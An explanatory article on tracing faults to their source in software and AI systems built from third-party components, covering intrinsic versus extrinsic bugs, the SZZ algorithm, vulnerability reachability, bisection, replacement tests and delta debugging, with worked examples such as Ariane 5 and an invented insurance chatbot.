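# Own Faults and Inherited Faults in AI Systems Built on Third-Party Components

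## Faults, dependencies and the parts of an AI system

Fault attribution means finding which component, change or stage of production caused a computer system to behave wrongly. It is an everyday task in software engineering because hardly any program consists only of code that its own team wrote. A typical program runs on one supplier's operating system, calls ready-made code from dozens of others and sends requests to services that other companies run. When the program goes wrong, the team has to find out early whether the defect is in its own code or in someone else's, because that determines who can repair it.

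Few firms that build AI products train a large model themselves. Most take one that another company has trained, adapt it or pay someone to adapt it, and build a product around it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers and cloud companies to data vendors and sellers of finished applications. The search started from 36 large model providers and could not see private deals, so the real network is larger. An auditor who finds that one of these products treats some people wrongly therefore has several companies to look at. One of the components, the trained model, was not written line by line, and nobody can read it as an engineer reads code. It is far from obvious how much of the software engineers' practice still applies to such a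 component.

### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system, which may or may not lead to a failure. A fault is "the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

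One line of code can illustrate a fault, an error and a failure. Suppose a courier charges 2 euros a kilogram, with a minimum of 5 euros, and a programmer who has forgotten the minimum writes `price = 2 * weight`. That line is the fault. It stays dormant for a parcel of 4 kilograms, because the price of 8 euros is correct. A parcel of 1 kilogram activates it, and the computer stores a price of 2 euros instead of 5. This wrong value is the error. If the customer has a voucher for free delivery, the next step overwrites the price with zero and the error disappears unnoticed. Without a voucher, the customer receives a bill for 2 euros, which is the failure.

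The program may have run for months on heavy parcels before the first light one arrived. So the date of a failure is weak evidence of when the fault was introduced, and the code that displays the wrong number may be far from the line that produced it.

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" are there because a chain of causes has no natural end. The programmer may have forgotten the minimum because the deadline was too short, and someone set that deadline. An earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001), calls fault "a concept that serves to stop recursion" and notes that the stopping point varies with the viewpoint, such as that of a developer, a repair shop or a semiconductor physicist. The stopping point may also lie outside the code. If the courier's written requirements did not include a minimum and the programmer followed them, the fault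 is in the requirements.

Other texts use these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can also be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. Under these definitions, the programmer's lapse is the error and the bad line of code is the resulting fault. The order used by Avižienis and colleagues (fault, then internal error, then visible failure) suits tracing better, because an investigator starts from the failure and works backwards through the machine's states.

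### Code that other people maintain

A library is ready-made code that a program calls instead of containing its own version. Libraries range from enormous to trivial. *Surviving Software Dependencies* (Cox, 2019) prints the whole of a published library that consists of a single eight-line function. When a program relies on a library that someone else makes and maintains, that library is a dependency of the program. Developers usually list their dependencies in a short file called a manifest, and a tool called a package manager downloads them (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Software Dependencies 2.0*).

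Each published release of a library, or package, carries a version number. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* defines a number with three parts. Starting from version 2.4.1, a bug fix that doesn't change the public interface produces 2.4.2, an addition that existing users can ignore produces 2.5.0, and a change incompatible with the old interface produces 3.0.0. Maintainers choose the number based on how they think a release changes the interface, and they can be mistaken about what it will break.

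A version control system, such as Git, records every change to a project's own source code, with its author and date, and can restore any earlier state. If a team updates a library from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.2, its version control usually records one changed line in the manifest. The library's maintainers keep the history of what changed inside the library. A program can therefore start to fail even though nobody has changed its own code, which is why researchers distinguish intrinsic bugs, which come from changes to the project's own code, from extrinsic ones.

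Libraries have dependencies too. *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* describes its author's website, whose software uses 20 libraries directly but requires building 181, because libraries depend on other libraries. A flaw at the far end of such a chain is in effect a flaw in the website. The same is true of AI software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference set of 48 open-source projects that people use to build and run AI systems. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those through all their own dependencies leads to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. These counts cover ordinary software, with source code and version numbers, and do not include the model.

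### How training sets the weights

A language model is a very large calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its weights are the numbers that determine which output a given input produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the simple processing units that make up the model. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with the one the example calls for, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the mismatch. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. This first stage produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the base model's weights, using a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

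A toy model with a single weight *w* shows what fine-tuning does to the numbers. Let the output be *w* × *x*, and let each training step move the weight by half of the remaining mismatch:

new *w* = *w* + 0.5 × (target − output) × *x*

Suppose the base developer trained on examples in which the right output is five times the input, so that *w* has settled at 5. A second company then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the right output is four times the input. With *x* = 1, the output is 5 and the target is 4, so the first step lowers *w* to 4.5. The company stops after a second step, which lowers it to 4.25. The file it ships contains only the 4.25, with no record of how much each stage contributed. A base model with a weight of 4.5 would have reached the same value after one fine-tuning step.

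Real models have billions of weights, and full fine-tuning can alter all of them. Cesarano and Monperrus describe adapters, which instead leave the base weights frozen and store the adjustments from training in a small separate file. The most common type is LoRA. In the toy case, the company would keep the 5 and ship −0.75 beside it. Anyone who has both files can then remove the adjustment and examine the base on its own, provided it is exactly the base for which the company trained the adapter.

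This is the main way a model differs from a library as a dependency. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and settings, whose behaviour a person can work out by reading them, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, compare the contributions to a fine-tuned model to the ingredients of a blended soup, which run together, unlike Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined. In their formal version, different base models and adaptations can yield a final model with the same behaviour, as with the two routes to 4.25. The argument applies to someone who has only the final model. An auditor who also has the base model and the fine-tuning data is in a better position, though how much better is a question for experiment.

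### What an AI system consists of

A model is not yet a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A system built on a language model usually has these parts:

| Part | What it is | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
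| Training data | The very large collection of text, images and other examples for the first stage of training | The base model's developer, largely from the internet, with help from data companies |
| Base model | The weights after that stage, together with a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes | One of a small number of well-funded developers |
| Fine-tuning data | A smaller set of examples for one task or style, often with labels or rankings from human annotators | The firm that wants the specialised model, or a data vendor |
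| Fine-tuned weights | The base weights after further training, or the base weights plus an adapter | The application builder, a contractor, or the base developer's own fine-tuning service |
| Serving stack | The software and hardware that run the model and deliver its output | A hosting company, from open-source programs and chip makers' products |
| Hosted API | The network interface through which other firms' programs send requests to the running model | The model's developer or a hosting company |
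| Harness | The code, prompts, tools and memory around the model, including any document search and content filters | The application builder, on top of open-source libraries |

The right-hand column is a simplification, because one company often fills several rows and one row can have two makers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sell the results as assistants for lawyers. In such arrangements, the downstream firm provides the data and expertise, while the upstream provider supplies the base model and the computers that run the fine-tuning. A system can also contain more than one model. Yasmin and colleagues examined 401 open-source projects that use pretrained models for a core function and found that 52.6% use more than one.

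### Whose fault is "own"?

Each party in the table works on its own part and receives the others, so whether a fault is its own or inherited depends on the party. Avižienis and colleagues write that when component A serves component B and A fails, A's failure "appears as an external fault to B". Suppose a hosting company misconfigures the software that runs a model, and the model's answers get worse. The misconfiguration is the hosting company's own fault, but it is an inherited fault for the firm whose application sends requests to that model. That firm's customers see only that the product is bad.

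Whether a fault is a firm's own or inherited depends on where the boundary of its system is drawn. A wrong setting on a supplier's machine is an inherited fault, but the same setting is the firm's own fault if the firm hosts the model on a machine in its own building. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) includes this kind of self-hosting in its breakdown of infrastructure roles. Describing a fault as inherited is therefore incomplete without naming the party that inherited it. The description also does not settle who is to blame, since the firm chose its supplier and could have tested what it received.

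### An insurer's claims assistant

In an invented example, an insurer offers its customers an online assistant that reads a letter about a loss and replies with the amount the policy covers. The insurer's staff wrote the application code and the prompts. The code uses an open-source retrieval library, maintained by volunteers, to find the relevant pages of the customer's policy. The code then sends the letter and those pages to a language model, which drafts the reply. The model began as an open-weight base model, whose weights anybody can download. A contractor fine-tuned it on old claims correspondence bought from a data vendor, and a hosting company runs the fine-tuned model and gives the insurer access through an API. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) would class the contractor as an intermediary, a firm that works between the model's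 developer and the company that deals with the public.

Some customers have paid for an add-on that raises their water damage cover from £5,000 to £8,000. The assistant gives the higher figure when they write in English but often gives the lower one when they write in Polish, so some of them claim less than the insurer owes them.

The insurer itself may have caused this. The assistant has a separate prompt for Polish letters, and the employee who translated it may have dropped the sentence about add-ons. The retrieval library may rank policy pages by how well they match the words of the letter, in which case a Polish letter would match an English page on add-ons poorly. The base model may handle Polish worse than English; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems underperform in languages less common in their training data. The purchased correspondence may also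 be the cause. If the Polish letters in it all came from people without the add-on, £5,000 was the right answer every time, and fine-tuning would have pushed the weights towards that figure for Polish letters in general. The hosting company may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can reduce accuracy, perhaps more in Polish than in English.

There is also an explanation in which no single part is defective by its maker's own standards. The tokenizer may cut Polish words into more pieces than English ones. The insurer's code limits the number of pieces that it sends to the model, and its staff chose the limit after tests with English letters. A long Polish letter would then push the last policy page, the one about the add-on, over the limit. That would be an interaction fault, in the sense of a failure that needs two components together and that neither produces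 alone. (Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for any fault that reaches a system from outside while it is in use.)

For the insurer, the mistranslated prompt would be an own fault, while the purchased letters, the base model and the hosting company's settings would be sources of inherited faults. The contractor would see the letters as inherited from the data vendor, but would be responsible for its own choice to train on them without checking them. More than one of the explanations may be true at once, and the customer reads the same sentence containing the £5,000 figure whichever are true.

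## Intrinsic and extrinsic bugs in software

A project's version control history doesn't always contain a bug's origin, because there are some bugs that no commit (one recorded change to the code) introduced. Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues found such bugs in two open-source projects, as they report in *How Bugs Are Born*. To show this, they needed a more exact definition of a bug's origin than engineers normally use, and later studies have adopted it.

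### A test run over every past version

The definition starts from the bug-fixing change, the commit in which developers fix a bug. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues then describe a hypothetical "perfect test" that can run on any earlier version of the project, fails whenever the bug is present, and passes otherwise. It checks each version against the requirements that applied at the time, using the dependencies the project then supported. Running the test backwards from the fix gives an unbroken series of failing versions. The commit that produced the oldest version in that series is the first-failing change.

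The investigator then has to find out why the failures began at that commit. If code in the commit caused them, the commit is also the bug-introducing change, and the bug is intrinsic. If the code was sound but a requirement, a specification or a dependency had changed, the bug is extrinsic and has no bug-introducing change. The project's history also has no entry for the bug's first-failing moment, when the program first misbehaved.

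One example comes from Elasticsearch, a search engine that can download plugins from the code-hosting site GitHub. About seven months after the developers wrote the download code, GitHub changed its API and the downloads stopped working. The first-failing moment was when GitHub made that change, and the first-failing change was the next commit the Elasticsearch developers made, even if it only corrected a spelling mistake.

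The test can blame the wrong commit if old versions are not run with the dependencies of their time. If the investigator tests old versions of Elasticsearch against GitHub's new API, every version that contains the download lines fails. The failures then stretch back seven months to the commit that added those lines, and that commit appears to have introduced the bug. Getting the right answer would require the old API, which only GitHub could restore. Old versions of ordinary programs are often hard to rebuild too. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues accept that nobody can run the perfect test in practice. They read the bug reports, the code and the developers' discussions, and reasoned from these whether each old version would have passed.

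They did this for 116 bugs. In Nova, a component of the OpenStack cloud software, 12 of 57 bugs (21%) were extrinsic, compared with 5 of 59 (9%) in Elasticsearch. They suggest that Nova has more because it runs close to the operating system on many different platforms, but they have no direct evidence for this.

These percentages are rough. The researchers could not classify 16 of the bugs, almost as many as the 17 they called extrinsic. One of their rules of thumb also favours the extrinsic label, because it allows them to assume that code was correct when it was written if the bug report came more than two years later. A fault that appears only on unusual input, like the courier's forgotten minimum price, can easily go unnoticed for longer than that.

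### How SZZ finds a culprit

Researchers who need the origins of thousands of bugs cannot reason through each one. Most use SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who first described it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005). It starts from a bug report and finds the commit that fixed the bug, usually by looking for the report's number in the commit message. For each line that the fix changed or deleted, it uses the version control system to find the earlier commit that last touched that line. It then rules out commits made after someone reported the bug, unless there is other evidence against them.

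In an example from Śliwerski and colleagues, a user reports a bug on 3 April 2003, and the later fix changes three lines. Earlier commits had last changed those lines on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June. The May and June commits came too late to have caused the reported bug, which leaves the February commit, which contains a division by zero.

SZZ works here because the faulty line and the repaired line are the same. An extrinsic bug has no faulty line. When the Elasticsearch developers adapted their download code to GitHub's new API, they changed lines that had been correct for seven months. SZZ traces those lines to the commit that wrote them and identifies that commit as the source of the bug. The date check does not rule the commit out, because it is older than the bug report. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues ran the original algorithm on 46 Nova bugs, 12 of which were not introduced by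 any commit. It returned 79 commits, of which 25 had introduced a bug.

Extrinsic bugs account for only part of this error rate. Errors can also arise when a fix tidies up unrelated lines, or when the last person to touch a line only reformatted it. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) points out that when a fix only adds lines, there are no changed or deleted lines to trace back. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial project histories with known answers and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. In the 14 histories of omission bugs where the fix only added code, no configuration returned any commit.

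Newer methods identify the commit that introduced a bug much more reliably, when such a commit exists. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave the coding agent Claude Code a repository and a bug fix, and let it choose how to search. In about 80% of runs, it went through the list of past commits before looking at individual changes, so it could find bug-introducing changes in files that the fix never touched. On 79 Java bugs, its F1 score was 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the best of ten rival methods. F1 combines the share of identified commits that are correct with the share of bug-introducing commits found. After the researchers corrected mistakes and ambiguities in the answer key, the agent's score rose to 0.938.

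The agent could answer that no commit introduced the bug. But developers had identified a bug-introducing commit for all 79 bugs, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would blame a commit when none was responsible. SZZBench has nearly the same limitation, since only 2 of its 279 histories have no bug-introducing commit. An auditor who uses such a tool should treat its answer as a possible cause to investigate, and should first check whether anything outside the code had changed.

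### The effect on bug prediction

Just-in-time bug prediction trains a statistical model on the commits that SZZ identifies as having introduced bugs, using features such as each commit's size and its author's experience. The model then flags risky new commits for review. If some of the commits SZZ identified did not introduce bugs, the model learns partly from noise.

*Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles, 2021) measured the effect of extrinsic bugs on an existing set of 1,880 OpenStack reports. Two raters spent over 250 hours classifying the reports and found 1,120 intrinsic bugs, 212 extrinsic bugs and 548 reports that did not describe a bug. Extrinsic bugs were 11% of the reports and 16% of the real bugs. The true share may be higher, because the raters counted a bug as intrinsic unless they saw evidence of an outside cause. Removing the extrinsic bugs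 cut the list of commits suspected of introducing bugs from 3,486 to 2,925, because 561 commits were listed only for bugs that no commit had introduced.

The researchers scored their prediction models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen commit that introduced a bug above a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. After they removed the extrinsic bugs, the models scored up to 16 percentage points higher than those in the earlier study that had used the full data. In a separate comparison, however, adding the extrinsic bugs to training data that otherwise held only intrinsic ones lowered the score by at most 3 points and in some settings raised it, an increase the researchers attribute to overfitting. They also report that models trained on all 1,880 bug reports scored up to 15 points above models trained on intrinsic bugs alone, which is hard to reconcile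 with the 16-point gain. The study shows that extrinsic bugs put false entries into the training data, but it remains unclear how much worse they make the predictions.

Extrinsic bugs also mean that the same code can be clean in one release and defective in another. In *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked for files that had not changed between two releases but that a dataset labelled clean in one and defective in the other. More than 90% of the releases they examined contained such files. Many of the labels are probably mistakes, but Liu and colleagues point out that both labels for a file can be right if a change in something the file depends on introduced an extrinsic bug between the releases.

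### Extrinsic bugs in npm packages

OpenStack is a single, unusually large project. Wright, Chen and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *InEx-Bug*, turned to npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, where small libraries depend on one another in long chains. They drew a random sample of 377 issues (reports that users file with a project) from 103 repositories. They labelled 105 intrinsic, 37 extrinsic, 222 not a bug and 13 unknown. So about a quarter of the 142 bugs whose origin they could determine came from outside the project. (They also give 9–21% as the extrinsic share in OpenStack, but the 9% is the figure for Elasticsearch.)

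Two annotators worked through the first 161 issues together in five rounds, discussing their disagreements after each. By the last round their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then labelled the remaining 216 issues alone. Another researcher independently classified 234 of the 377 issues, and the team settled the differences by discussion. This is good evidence that different people can apply the definitions in the same way, but weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because everyone read the same reports and discussions, and a maintainer who wrongly blamed a dependency could have misled them all.

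| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by October 2025 | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| Median time to close | 8.9 days | 10.2 days |
| Closed through a code change, among closed issues | 56.7% | 28.1% |
| Median size of that change | 51 lines | 11 lines |
| Reopened | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| Median time from closing to reopening | 87 days | 157 days |

The difference in code changes is unsurprising, because a maintainer can often do nothing about an extrinsic bug except wait for somebody else's release. Typical closing times are similar, although the slowest extrinsic bugs took more than 500 days and no intrinsic bug took more than 275. The large difference in reopening rates rests on about four reopened issues in each group, and one more or one fewer would change the extrinsic rate by about three percentage points. Wright and colleagues present the comparisons as descriptions of the sample, not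 as tests of a hypothesis.

Labelling by hand is slow, and automated methods cannot yet isolate extrinsic bugs. In *BuggIn*, Bhandari and Rodríguez-Pérez (2023) trained classifiers on the text of the 1,880 OpenStack reports. The best one identified intrinsic bugs from the titles alone with an F1 score of 78%. It puts all other reports into one group, so it cannot distinguish a bug in a dependency from a request for a new feature.

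### Cases that strain the definition

Wright and colleagues count a bug as extrinsic if its cause came from outside the project, even if the project fixed it by changing its own code. For example, Elasticsearch's developers had to adapt their own code to GitHub's new API. An auditor who sees that a supplier's customer patched its own product therefore cannot conclude that the customer made the mistake.

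A failure inside a library call can come from either an intrinsic or an extrinsic bug. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues contrast two bugs that involve numpy, a Python library for numerical work. In one, a project's code relied on numpy's `arange` function to return a different data type from the one it returned. The documentation explains that `arange` infers the type from its input, so the project's line was wrong from the start and the bug is intrinsic. In the other, a project correctly called a numpy function that splits arrays, but the function gave wrong results for arrays with more than about two billion elements, so the researchers class that bug as extrinsic.

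The array example does not fit their own rule very well. Under that rule, a bug is extrinsic if no change in the project's source code caused the test to fail, but here the test started to fail when the project added the call. The two numpy bugs really differ in which side departed from the documentation.

That criterion gives a different answer from the perfect test when callers rely on behavior the documentation doesn't guarantee. In 2010 the maintainers of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, released a faster version of `memcpy`, a function that copies a block of memory. The C standard leaves the result undefined if the source and destination overlap. The old version still copied many overlapping blocks correctly, but the new one did not, and users of Adobe's Flash player on Linux began to hear distorted sound. Under the written standard, Adobe's code was wrong from the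 start, so the bug is intrinsic. But a test of the player would have passed with the old glibc and failed only after the update, which makes the bug extrinsic.

Such cases are common enough that engineers have named the pattern Hyrum's law. If a library has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not the documentation guarantees it. In these cases, an investigator does better to record separately what the written agreement allowed and which event triggered the failure than to force both into one label. If nobody wrote down what the library should do, the investigator can record only the triggering event.

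A change of requirement can be harder to notice than a change of library, because it may not involve any new code. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Its navigation unit ran software from the older Ariane 4. Part of that software converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. According to the official inquiry, the engineers had protected four of seven such conversions against overflow. They left this one unprotected because they believed the value would stay well within range, as it did on Ariane 4.

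This bug is extrinsic for the team that wrote the software for Ariane 4, because the code met its requirement and other people later gave it a new one. It looks more like an own fault for the Ariane 5 project, which chose to reuse the code and did not test it with the new rocket's trajectory. Even the perfect test would not have settled which kind of bug this was without further judgement. The inquiry found that the navigation unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory data, so the software would have passed a test based strictly on that document right up to the launch.

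### Present, reached and triggered

The unprotected conversion was in the software on every Ariane 4 flight, and the computer executed it each time. It did no harm because the number was never large enough to trigger the defect. A defect can also be in code that the program never runs. An auditor who finds a known defect in a component has therefore shown only that it is present, not that the system executes it or supplies the input that triggers it.

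Security teams use scanners to compare the packages in a product with public databases of known vulnerabilities. For a product with hundreds of indirect dependencies, a scan can produce a long list of matches. Reachability analysis helps shorten the list. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and checks whether any path leads to the vulnerable function from the places where the program starts or receives input. If there is no path, the flaw is probably harmless in that product.

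The word "probably" is necessary because call graphs are imperfect. Some programs choose which function to call only while they run, for instance from a name in a settings file, and a tool that reads the code may miss such a call. The tool may also report a path that no real input could follow. Watching the program run avoids these false paths but reveals only the functions called during the observation.

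Vendors can publish their conclusions in a VEX statement (short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which gives a product one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists five standard reasons for "not affected". Take a photo-printing program and a known flaw in an image library, which lets an attacker take over the computer with a malformed TIFF picture:

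| Reason for "not affected" | What it would mean for the photo program |
|---|---|
| Component not present | The program does not contain the image library |
| Vulnerable code not present | The vendor built the library without its TIFF reader |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The TIFF reader is there, but the program never calls it |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The program opens only TIFF files that the vendor supplies |
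| Inline mitigations already exist | The program rejects malformed files before the library reads them |

The first two reasons mean that the defect is absent, while the other three mean that it is present but an attacker cannot exploit it. A VEX statement is also the vendor's own claim, which a customer may not be able to check.

A "not affected" status can become wrong without any change to the library. Suppose the photo program never used the TIFF reader, and its developers then add a feature that lets customers upload TIFF pictures. Their code calls the library as the documentation prescribes. After that commit, an attacker can take over the computer, and a test for the vulnerability fails for the first time. The defect was already in the library, but the commit is the first-failing change, and SZZ might well identify it as the change that introduced the bug.

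## How engineers trace a software failure to one component

Reachability analysis starts from a known defect, but more often a team has only a failure and must work back to the component that caused it. Engineers mostly do this by changing one thing, running the program again and seeing whether the failure is still there.

Suppose the courier from the pricing example bills its business customers monthly. Its billing program reads each customer's list of parcels with a spreadsheet library that volunteers maintain. This month, after several updates, one customer's bill is far too high.

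### A minimal reproducing case

The customer's file has 3,000 rows. An engineer deletes half of them and runs the rest through both the current program and last month's version. If the two bills differ, she keeps those rows; otherwise she switches to the half she deleted. She repeats this about twelve times, until only one row is left, a parcel whose weight the customer wrote as "1,5", with a decimal comma. The current program charges 30 euros for it instead of the minimum of 5.

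Next she removes code until she has a three-line program that passes the text "1,5" to the library and prints the number it returns, 15. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes an algorithm that automates this kind of search, for inputs as well as for code changes.

If the library is documented to accept decimal commas, the engineer can conclude from the small program that the fault is in the library, because the program contains none of the courier's billing code. If the library is documented to accept only decimal points, the courier's program should have converted the text first. If the documentation covers neither, the engineer knows where the wrong number arises but not which side is at fault.

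Shrinking a failing input can replace one failure with another. If the engineer deletes the heading row, the bill may be wrong because the program now misreads the columns, so she has to check after each cut that the original error still occurs. Many investigations also begin without a failing test. Of the 60 bugs from crash reports in *SBEST* (2024), only 2 had a test that triggers the fault.

### Bisection over versions

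When an earlier version worked, the engineer can search the version history instead of the input. In bisection, the engineer tests the version halfway between a good one and a bad one. If that version fails, the first bad version is in the earlier half; otherwise it is in the later half. Each test halves the range, so 1,000 versions need about ten tests. *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) gives an example from the Linux kernel in which Git estimates 14 steps for 10,928 revisions.

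As the Elasticsearch case showed, the engineer has to test each old version with the dependencies it used at the time. A manifest often allows a range of versions, such as any 2.4 release, and the package manager then installs the newest version in that range. To prevent this, she pins each dependency to an exact version, usually with a lockfile, which lists every package that was installed for the program, including indirect dependencies.

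With pinned libraries, the search ends at a commit that changes one line of the courier's manifest to update the spreadsheet library from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.2. The engineer can then keep the courier's code fixed and bisect the library's own history between those two releases. If that leads to a commit that rewrote how the library reads numbers, she has good evidence that this change set off the failure. Whether the change was a mistake still depends on what the library's maintainers had promised.

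A single wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half of the versions, and later tests cannot correct the mistake. Suppose a fault shows up in only 80% of runs of a bad version and never in a good one. If the search tests five bad versions once each, it classifies all five correctly with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Running each version three times, and calling it bad if any run fails, raises this to about 96%. Couder reports that kernel developers asked for such repetition because small differences in the compiler's output can make some bugs appear or disappear.

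Branches can lead an engineer to blame the wrong commit. Suppose a bug entered the shared code before two branches split, and a developer later fixed it on the main branch only. An engineer who knows that the main branch is good and the development branch is bad might search only the commits made on the development branch since the split. She would then blame the first of those commits, although it only inherited the bug. Git guards against this by testing the branches' common ancestor first. Sometimes several neighbouring versions do not build, and then bisection can only narrow the search to a list of possible commits.

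### The replacement test

Bisection narrows down when the failure began. The replacement test asks whether it goes away when the engineer exchanges one component for a reference version and keeps everything else fixed. In the courier's case, the old code with the old library gives correct bills and the new code with the new library does not. She runs the two mixed combinations:

| Old code, new library | New code, old library | What the results suggest |
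|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The library update alone sets off the failure |
| Passes | Fails | The courier's own change alone sets it off |
| Passes | Passes | The failure needs both changes |
| Fails | Fails | Either change is enough by itself |

Engineers who say the fault is in the dependency usually base this on the first row. That row establishes only that the update contains the trigger, and removing the trigger does not necessarily remove the fault.

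Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, gives a real case. DDD was a graphical front end for the debugger GDB. After GDB moved from version 4.16 to 4.17, DDD no longer passed a program's arguments on. The old GDB had described them with a sentence that began "Arguments to give program being debugged", and the new one began it with "Argument list". DDD read that sentence to find the arguments and could not parse the new wording. Restoring the old GDB text cured the failure, so a replacement test would have pointed to GDB. But GDB's new sentence was correct English, and the lasting repair was a change to DDD. (As with Elasticsearch, the place of the repair does not settle whose mistake it was either.)

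A replacement test can also wrongly clear a faulty component. If version 2.4.1 of the library already had the same defect, the failure remains after the exchange and the library appears not to be the cause. Ariane 5's backup navigation unit is an extreme example, because it was identical to the primary unit and had the same defect. The engineer needs good reason to believe that the reference version does not have the suspected defect.

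### Stubs

Sometimes the engineer can't install another version of the dependency, for instance when it is a service on another company's machines. She can then replace it with a stub, a small piece of code that accepts the same calls and returns answers she has fixed in advance. Suppose her stub returns 1.5 for the problem parcel. If the bill is still wrong, the courier's code has a fault that produces a wrong bill even from correct input. If the bill becomes correct, the error depends on something about the real dependency's reply, so she records that reply and compares it with the documentation.

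A correct bill with the stub does not prove that the dependency is at fault. A stub usually responds immediately and in a simple form, while the real service may take two seconds or add a field that its documentation permits but the courier's code cannot handle. The stub also reflects its author's understanding of the dependency. If the courier's staff misread the documentation, they may build the same mistake into both the billing code and the stub, and the two will work together without errors.

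### Delta debugging

Bisection assumes that changes come in an order and that one of them causes the failure. Zeller could assume neither when he traced a failure in GDB. He had the source code of two releases that differed in 178,000 lines, and no record of the steps between them. His method, delta debugging, treats the differences as separate changes and applies subsets of them to the old version. It looks for a minimal failure-inducing set, which no longer causes the failure if any change is left out.

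It begins like bisection, by testing each half of the changes. If one half fails, the search continues there. If both halves pass although the whole set fails, the failure needs something from each half. The method then searches one half while it keeps all of the other half applied, and afterwards does the reverse. In one of Zeller's examples there are eight changes, and the program fails only when changes 3 and 6 are both present:

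| Test | Changes applied | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Passes | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Passes | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 + 5, 6, 7, 8 | Passes | |
| 4 | 3, 4 + 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | Search among 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 3 + 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | 3 belongs to the set |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 + 5, 6 | Fails | Search among 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 + 5 | Passes | 6 is necessary |
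| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 + 6 | Fails | 5 is not |

Zeller's printed example stops after the seventh test, but his algorithm requires the eighth because change 5 might also have been needed. Testing every possible combination of changes would have taken 256 tests instead of eight.

If change 3 is in the courier's code and change 6 is in the library, this is an interaction fault. Undoing either change fixes the failure, so an engineer who replaced only one component would blame that one. She could make the opposite mistake if two faults were each enough to cause the failure. Replacing either component alone would leave the failure in place, so she might wrongly rule out both.

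*Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called degree of responsibility to distinguish faults that cause a failure only together from faults that are each sufficient to cause it. A part's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of parts that includes it, where altering the whole set changes the outcome but altering only some of it does not. When changes 3 and 6 cause a failure only together, altering either one prevents it, so each has a responsibility of 1. When two faults are each sufficient, both must be removed, so each has a responsibility of ½. These values measure how directly a part controls the failure. They are not shares of blame, since they add up to 2 in the first case.

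In practice, the main obstacle is that some combinations of changes do not work at all. Zeller split the GDB differences into 8,721 changes, and rebuilding the program took 370 seconds on average, so trying them one by one would have taken 37 days. Most of the first 457 tests gave no usable result. When this happens, the next tests use smaller groups of changes, which depart less from a version known to work. Isolating the reworded sentence took 470 tests and 48 hours. Grouping changes by directory, file and shared names reduced this to 289 tests and 20 hours.

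The method is guaranteed to find a minimal set if every combination of changes gives a clear result, adding changes to a failing combination never makes it pass, and the failure has only one cause. If the failure has several independent causes, the method returns one of them, and the engineer has to undo it and search again.

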